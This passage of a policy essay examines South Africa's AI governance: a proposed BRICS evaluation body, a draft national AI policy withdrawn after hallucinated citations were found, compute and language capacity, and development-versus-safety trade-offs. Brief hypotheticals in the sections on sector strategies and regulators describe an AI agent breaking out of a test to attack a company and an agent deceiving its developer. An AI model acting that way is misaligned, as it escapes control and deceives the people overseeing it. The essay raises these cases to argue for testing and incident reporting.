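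Molobela's account of the interview does not mention the BRICS mechanism. South Africa was seeking UN backing that week for its other proposed expert body, the panel on inequality. The government may have wanted to keep the AI proposal inside BRICS, or it may not yet have had a plan to present.

South Africa has been concerned with development throughout. At the General Assembly, it wanted Africans to take part in AI research and governance, according to Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*. In New Delhi, just before he turned to AI, Ramaphosa said in *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth* that minerals should be processed where they are mined. The case for sovereign AI capacity is similar, because a country that supplies data and buys back finished models gets little of the profit.

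### A national policy with invented sources

South Africa has achieved less at home. Its Cabinet approved a draft National AI Policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. The news outlet News24 then discovered that several academic sources cited in the draft did not exist. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

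As many as six references in the draft AI policy were AI hallucinations, plausible details that a language model makes up, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The department suspended two officials while it investigated. In June, Cabinet approved withdrawing the policy so that officials could rework it and set national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A notice in the Government Gazette formalised the withdrawal on 12 June.

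Six false references got past the department and the Cabinet, and an outside newsroom found them about two weeks after publication. They do not make the policy wrong, but they are a strong local example of why the people who produce a document, or a model, should not be the only ones who check it.

The replacement is late. The department originally planned to send a new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. On 21 September, eight days after Ramaphosa's speech, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reported that Malatsi was promising the replacement by March. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the public will be able to comment only after Cabinet has seen the draft. When Parliament's communications committee asked about the redraft in November, officials said they had no mandate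 to brief it. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that MPs were considering a dedicated AI Act.

Whitehead (2026) found in August, in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, that the withdrawal had also left the country off the World Bank's map of countries with a national AI strategy. Jiang's study of BRICS, however, lists a 2024 strategy for South Africa. The two lists probably differ over whether to count the policy framework that the government published that year, which the withdrawn draft was meant to extend.

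In another change, the new policy will leave each sector to write its own AI strategy, with guidelines from the government, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*. This makes sense for most uses, because a health department knows more about faulty diagnoses than a communications department does. It suits frontier AI less well. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company does not fall under health, mining or banking, so every sector could assume that another one was dealing with it.

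Existing regulators cover some uses of AI. The Information Regulator enforces the data protection law, which limits decisions made solely by automated profiling and requires organisations to report leaks of personal information. Financial and medical regulators can act when banks or clinics use AI. None of them is responsible for testing frontier models. If an AI agent stole patient records from a Johannesburg hospital, the hospital would have to report the leak, but if an agent deceived its developer without touching anyone's personal data, the law would probably not require a report. South Africa would have to pass a new law to comply with its own proposal on mandatory incident reports.

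It would also have to decide which part of government is in charge. Malatsi's department writes the national policy, Nzimande's science department signed the agreement on China's AI organisation, and the president announced the BRICS mechanism.

### Computers and researchers

South Africa's main public computer for research is Lengau, at the Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town. MPs who visited in August described its computing power as "world-class" in a committee statement, Parliament of South Africa's *Committee on Science Visits National Integrated Cyber Infrastructure System*. But by October the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), which runs the centre, was warning of an AI computing gap, according to van Rooyen (2026), *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap*.

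Lengau, the CSIR's supercomputer, dates from 2016 and consists mostly of general-purpose processors, which are better suited to weather forecasting and chemistry than to large AI models. Finland has offered to help South African researchers use Lumi, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, but *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in November that the two countries had no deal yet.

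Private companies may provide more capacity sooner. In August, three firms announced an AI cloud in South Africa with more than 400 of Nvidia's B300 chips (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). They expect it to reach 7.2 exaflops, or 7.2 billion billion calculations a second. That is about 18 petaflops per chip, which these chips reach only with very low-precision arithmetic. Such arithmetic is usually good enough for running AI models, but Lengau's rating of about one petaflop is for much more precise work, so the new system would not be thousands of times faster at physics.

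Each server in this cloud has eight chips with more than 2,000 gigabytes of combined memory, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would fit on one server and Kimi K3 on two. A South African team could therefore test the best open-weight models on a small part of the cloud, without leaving the country or owning a supercomputer. It would have to pay commercial rates, though, and the companies have not disclosed the size of the investment, a starting date or how much capacity customers have already booked.

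The country also has groups that could start the work. They include the University of Pretoria group around Vukosi Marivate, the South African member of the UN panel, and a state-funded centre for digital language resources at North-West University. The University of Cape Town hosts an African hub on AI safety, supported by Canadian and British aid. Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company, has released a model with 0.4 billion parameters for five African languages, including isiZulu and isiXhosa. Kimi K3 has 7,000 times as many parameters. Groups of this size can test how foreign models behave in African languages, but they cannot build competing models.

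### What mobile money did for Kenya

People who hope for leapfrogging usually think of mobile phones and mobile money. Many African households got a mobile phone without ever having a landline. In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which let people without bank accounts send money by text message. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who adds the amount to the customer's phone account. The customer can then send it to a relative, who collects cash from another agent.

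The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack measured M-Pesa's long-run effects in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016). They compared the 2014 spending of households that had gained many nearby agents in M-Pesa's early years with that of households that had gained few. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty. Households headed by women benefited most, and an estimated 185,000 women moved from farming into business or retail.

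Jack and Suri had already found one likely reason. After a shock such as illness or a lost job, families without M-Pesa cut their spending by about 7%, while those with it hardly cut theirs, because relatives could send them money quickly and cheaply.

Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere challenged the poverty estimate in 2019. M-Pesa agents may have set up where incomes would have grown anyway, in which case the estimate credits M-Pesa with growth it did not cause. A woman who opens a stall may also take customers from the stall next door, so counting new businesses without counting those that close exaggerates the gain. The critics added that much of Safaricom's profit goes to foreign shareholders and that easy phone loans have pushed some users into debt.

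Suri and Jack argued that the spread of M-Pesa agents did not simply follow prosperity, but they had no randomised comparison to prove it. The finding about shocks is more convincing because the mechanism is direct. Even if the poverty estimate is right, M-Pesa moved only one household in fifty above the poverty line over about seven years. This was a very good result for a payment service, but most poor households stayed poor.

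South African supporters of leapfrogging seldom mention that M-Pesa failed in their own country. Vodacom launched the service there in 2010, hoping for 10 million customers, and closed it in 2016 with about 76,000 active users. A far larger share of South Africans than Kenyans already had bank accounts, and stricter banking rules made the service harder to run. Leapfrogging works best where the older technology is missing. By that reasoning, an AI tutor should help most in schools without enough teachers, and an AI medical assistant in clinics without doctors.

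### What AI has done in poorer countries so far

The best evidence so far comes from schools. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor had raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. A gain of that size would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. In 2025 De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank reported a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from six weeks of after-school sessions in Nigeria in which pupils practised English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance.

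These are large effects for such short programmes. But teachers ran the sessions in both trials, so neither supports replacing them. The Nigerian pupils also got extra lessons that the comparison group did not, so some of their gain may have come from the extra time. Google has a commercial interest in the Sierra Leone result, though it also published the awkward finding that stronger pupils gained most.

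Nicholas Otis and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average it made no difference, but businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling ones did about 8% worse. M-Pesa, by contrast, did the most for households headed by women, who tended to be poorer. If AI mostly helps people who can already judge its advice, it could raise average results while widening inequality, which was Ramaphosa's worry in Rio.

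Evidence from health care is somewhat encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, studied almost 40,000 visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant checking their decisions made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. Their patients did not report significantly better recoveries. Most visits were for minor illnesses that get better anyway, so a much larger study might find a benefit, but nobody has shown one yet.

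AI's effects on employment matter more in South Africa than almost anywhere. The official unemployment rate was 33.7% in the third quarter of 2026, with 8.6 million people out of work, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). The rate rises to about 44% if it includes another 4.6 million people who were available but not looking for work, or looking but not available. The economy added 101,000 jobs that quarter, while the labour force grew by 198,000.

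In 2025 the International Labour Organization estimated that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI. The share was 34% in rich countries and 11% in the poorest, where most people farm or sell goods by hand. The exposed jobs in poorer countries tend to be the formal office jobs that young people with a school certificate hope for, so the lower share may not mean that these countries have less to lose.

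The risk to jobs is clearest in call centres. South African governments have courted British and American companies for years to bring call-centre work to Cape Town and Durban, because it employs young people without degrees. The consultancies Caribou and Genesis Analytics estimated in 2025 that AI could affect up to 40% of the tasks in Africa's outsourcing industry by 2030. The estimate covers tasks rather than whole jobs, and AI could affect a task by speeding it up as well as by replacing the person who does it.

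Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The workers resolved 15% more problems an hour, and beginners improved much more. If the number of calls stayed the same, the company could do the same work with about 13% fewer people. If the lower cost attracted new clients, it might hire more. The assistant dates from 2020 and 2021 and only suggested replies to a person. AI agents now handle many enquiries from beginning to end, so the threat to jobs in 2026 is probably greater than the study suggests.

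Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment concerns entry-level office workers in rich countries. South Africa could lose jobs that those countries only recently moved there, and it has far less money to support the people who held them.

### What AI needs that mobile money did not

M-Pesa ran on basic phones and an existing network, and a transfer used very little data. AI needs more of almost everything.

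| | Mobile money in Kenya, 2007 | An AI tutor or health assistant today |
|---|---|---|
| Device and connection | Basic phone with text messages | Usually a smartphone and a data connection |
| Computing | A modest central system | Large numbers of specialised chips, often abroad |
| Electricity | Enough to charge a phone | The same for the user, plus a steady supply for a data centre |
| Language | A few short menus | Large amounts of text and speech in each language |
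| Checking the service | Compare balances with the money held | Test thousands of answers, and repeat after each update |

*Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah et al., 2026), a study of AI infrastructure in Africa, reports that fewer than half of Africans have a reliable grid connection. An ordinary data centre uses as much electricity in a year as 25,000 to 100,000 households. South Africa had blackouts on most days of 2023 and has had far fewer since, but many businesses still remember them when deciding where to put expensive machines.

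A pupil can use a model in a foreign data centre, so the power problem mainly limits sovereign capacity. Distance is less of a burden than people sometimes suggest. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements in which a signal from Africa took 74 to 84 milliseconds to reach a large cloud provider and return, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. That delay can spoil a spoken conversation if several others add to it, but nobody reading a written answer would notice it.

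Paying is a bigger obstacle. Cloud companies mostly charge in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency immediately makes the same service more expensive. They also expect bank cards and rarely accept mobile money, which let Africans skip the banks but is of little help to a start-up in Accra that wants to rent an AI chip.

The chips come overwhelmingly from one American company, Nvidia. Manouan and colleagues also blame a US system that sorted most countries into restricted tiers for chip exports. The US government withdrew that rule in May 2025, but the episode showed how quickly Washington can change the terms. South Africa is better placed than its neighbours because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have data centres there, though these seem to hold few of the newest chips.

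Language data take longer to obtain than chips. South Africa has twelve official languages, and developers have trained their models mostly on English. Developers also choose tokens, the pieces of text they charge for, to suit common languages, so an isiZulu sentence usually needs more of them. If it needs twice as many, a school pays twice as much for the same lesson. The lesson may also be worse. The medical mistranslations that the UN panel found in Tigrinya show how serious an error can be when neither the developer nor the buyer has checked.

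Dependence on foreign suppliers is not entirely new. Kenya benefited from M-Pesa even though Britain's Vodafone developed it and its main servers were in Germany until 2015. But a payment system is fairly easy to check from outside, because customers know at once if money is missing. An AI tutor is harder to check, because a pupil who gets a wrong explanation may never find out.

### The argument for putting development first

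At the UN in September, India defended each country's right to develop AI in line with its own priorities, Channel Africa reported. The declaration from India's February AI Impact Summit has seven pillars, including training, affordable access and economic growth, but only one is about trustworthy AI. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that 91 countries and international organisations voluntarily endorsed the text. Most governments seem to agree that access comes first.

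The best argument for that order is that AI should be judged against what people have now. A regulator in Europe may compare an AI medical assistant with a good family doctor and decide it isn't good enough. A nurse in a rural clinic in Limpopo may have no doctor to consult, so the assistant only has to be better than nothing. A rule that keeps it out of both places until it matches the European doctor therefore harms patients in South Africa, even though it protects those in Europe.

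The cost of approval makes this worse. Suppose approval costs $1 million per country and a company expects to earn $300,000 a year from South African schools. The company would launch its AI tutor in Germany and skip South Africa, even if the tutor was safe. Rules aimed at biological weapons could have this effect on unrelated products.

South Africa has seen the harm that delay can do. In the early 2000s President Thabo Mbeki's government held back antiretroviral drugs for HIV, partly because he thought they were dangerously toxic. The drugs did have side effects, but they were far less dangerous than the disease. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

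That history is also a reason not to ignore evaluation. Scientists had already tested the drugs and independent evidence showed that they worked, but the government wrongly rejected it. A trusted evaluator can tell a minister when a fear is exaggerated, so supporters of rapid development should want one.

### The reply from countries that import AI

Countries that buy AI from abroad take on risks they cannot inspect. A hospital in Durban might use an American model that its developer tested in English on questions from American patients. The developer can update the model overnight. If the model then starts giving bad advice in isiZulu, South African officials have no right to see the test results or even to learn that other hospitals have complained. The US government has more power over the developer but no particular reason to look for mistakes in isiZulu.

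Some AI risks also reach countries that buy no AI. In 2021 a cyberattack on Transnet, the state freight company, disrupted South Africa's main container ports. In 2024 another cut off public hospitals' access to test results from the National Health Laboratory Service. Neither attack required advanced AI. If AI makes such attacks easier, South Africa will suffer more of them whatever it decides about AI in its own schools, partly because of foreign developers' weak safeguards. Putting development first does not protect against these attacks, because they do not result from development.

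Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the General Assembly that the Global South cannot become "a destination for data centres while decisions about AI are made elsewhere". He was talking about control over AI as much as its safety. Data centres bring the host country rent and a few jobs and use a lot of electricity, but the country does not automatically learn anything about the models they run.

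Hardware suppliers make a related case. President Ntuli, who runs the technology company HPE's South African business, wants the country to control more of its own AI infrastructure, data and skills, according to *South Africa Must Build Its Own Sovereign AI Capability* (2026). Ntuli points out that companies moved to foreign cloud services for good reasons and then found it hard to leave. This point about lock-in is sound, but HPE sells the kind of equipment that a sovereign AI programme would buy, which is a reason to doubt how much of it the country needs.

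The reply's strongest point is its call for evidence, and its weakest is its call to require permission before every use. M-Pesa is a useful precedent. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom start the service before the country had a law on mobile money. When banks complained in 2008, the finance ministry ordered an audit, which found the service sound, and M-Pesa kept growing. Launching first and auditing later would be reasonable for a mathematics tutor, but too risky for an open-weight model that might help someone make a pathogen, since nobody could recall the model after its release.

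### Where money could force a choice

Ramaphosa tried to satisfy both sides by asking for evaluation and "simultaneous investment" in sovereign AI capacity. The investment can help with evaluation, because chips that train a speech model in isiXhosa can also test DeepSeek, and a researcher who has built a model knows where others are likely to fail. Evaluation can also speed up adoption, because a health department that trusts a good test result does not have to repeat the test.

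Sharing the tests among BRICS countries would help with the problem of small markets. If eleven governments each demanded their own $1 million approval, a developer would pay $11 million. If they accepted one shared evaluation of the underlying model and each checked only local uses, the developer would avoid most of that cost. Shared testing is probably the best answer South Africa can give to governments that fear safety rules will slow them down.

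South Africa would still have to find $5.5 million a year for its share of a BRICS evaluator. If an eight-chip server costs about half a million dollars, the same money would buy eleven servers, or 88 chips, every year. Universities would notice the new chips, while the public might never notice a test report, so a finance minister who had to cut one would find it easier to cut the tests.

Skilled people are scarcer than chips, and a researcher who spends a year testing whether models help with cyberattacks can't spend that year building a reading tutor for children in Mthatha.

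Testing and training can also conflict because they need the same data. Suppose a university collects 10,000 medical questions in isiZulu. Developers would like to train on all of them, which would make their models better for isiZulu speakers. But questions reserved for testing have to stay secret, so the university would have to withhold some of its best material from training when isiZulu data is already scarce.

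If South Africa can afford only one thing at first, it should test the models that its own hospitals, schools and power companies plan to use. One rented server would be enough for most open-weight models. The results would help ministers buy better products, and the team would gain experience that it could later offer to BRICS. The team would learn little about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control, because testing for those requires specialists and security that South Africa would do better to share with others.

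South Africa's new AI policy will probably come too late to shape the 2027 budget. The finance minister normally presents the budget in February, and the financial year starts in April. The policy should reach Cabinet by March and still needs public comment. South Africa could therefore arrive at China's BRICS summit in 2027 asking ten other governments to pay for an evaluator before it has approved its own AI policy or set aside any money for the evaluator.
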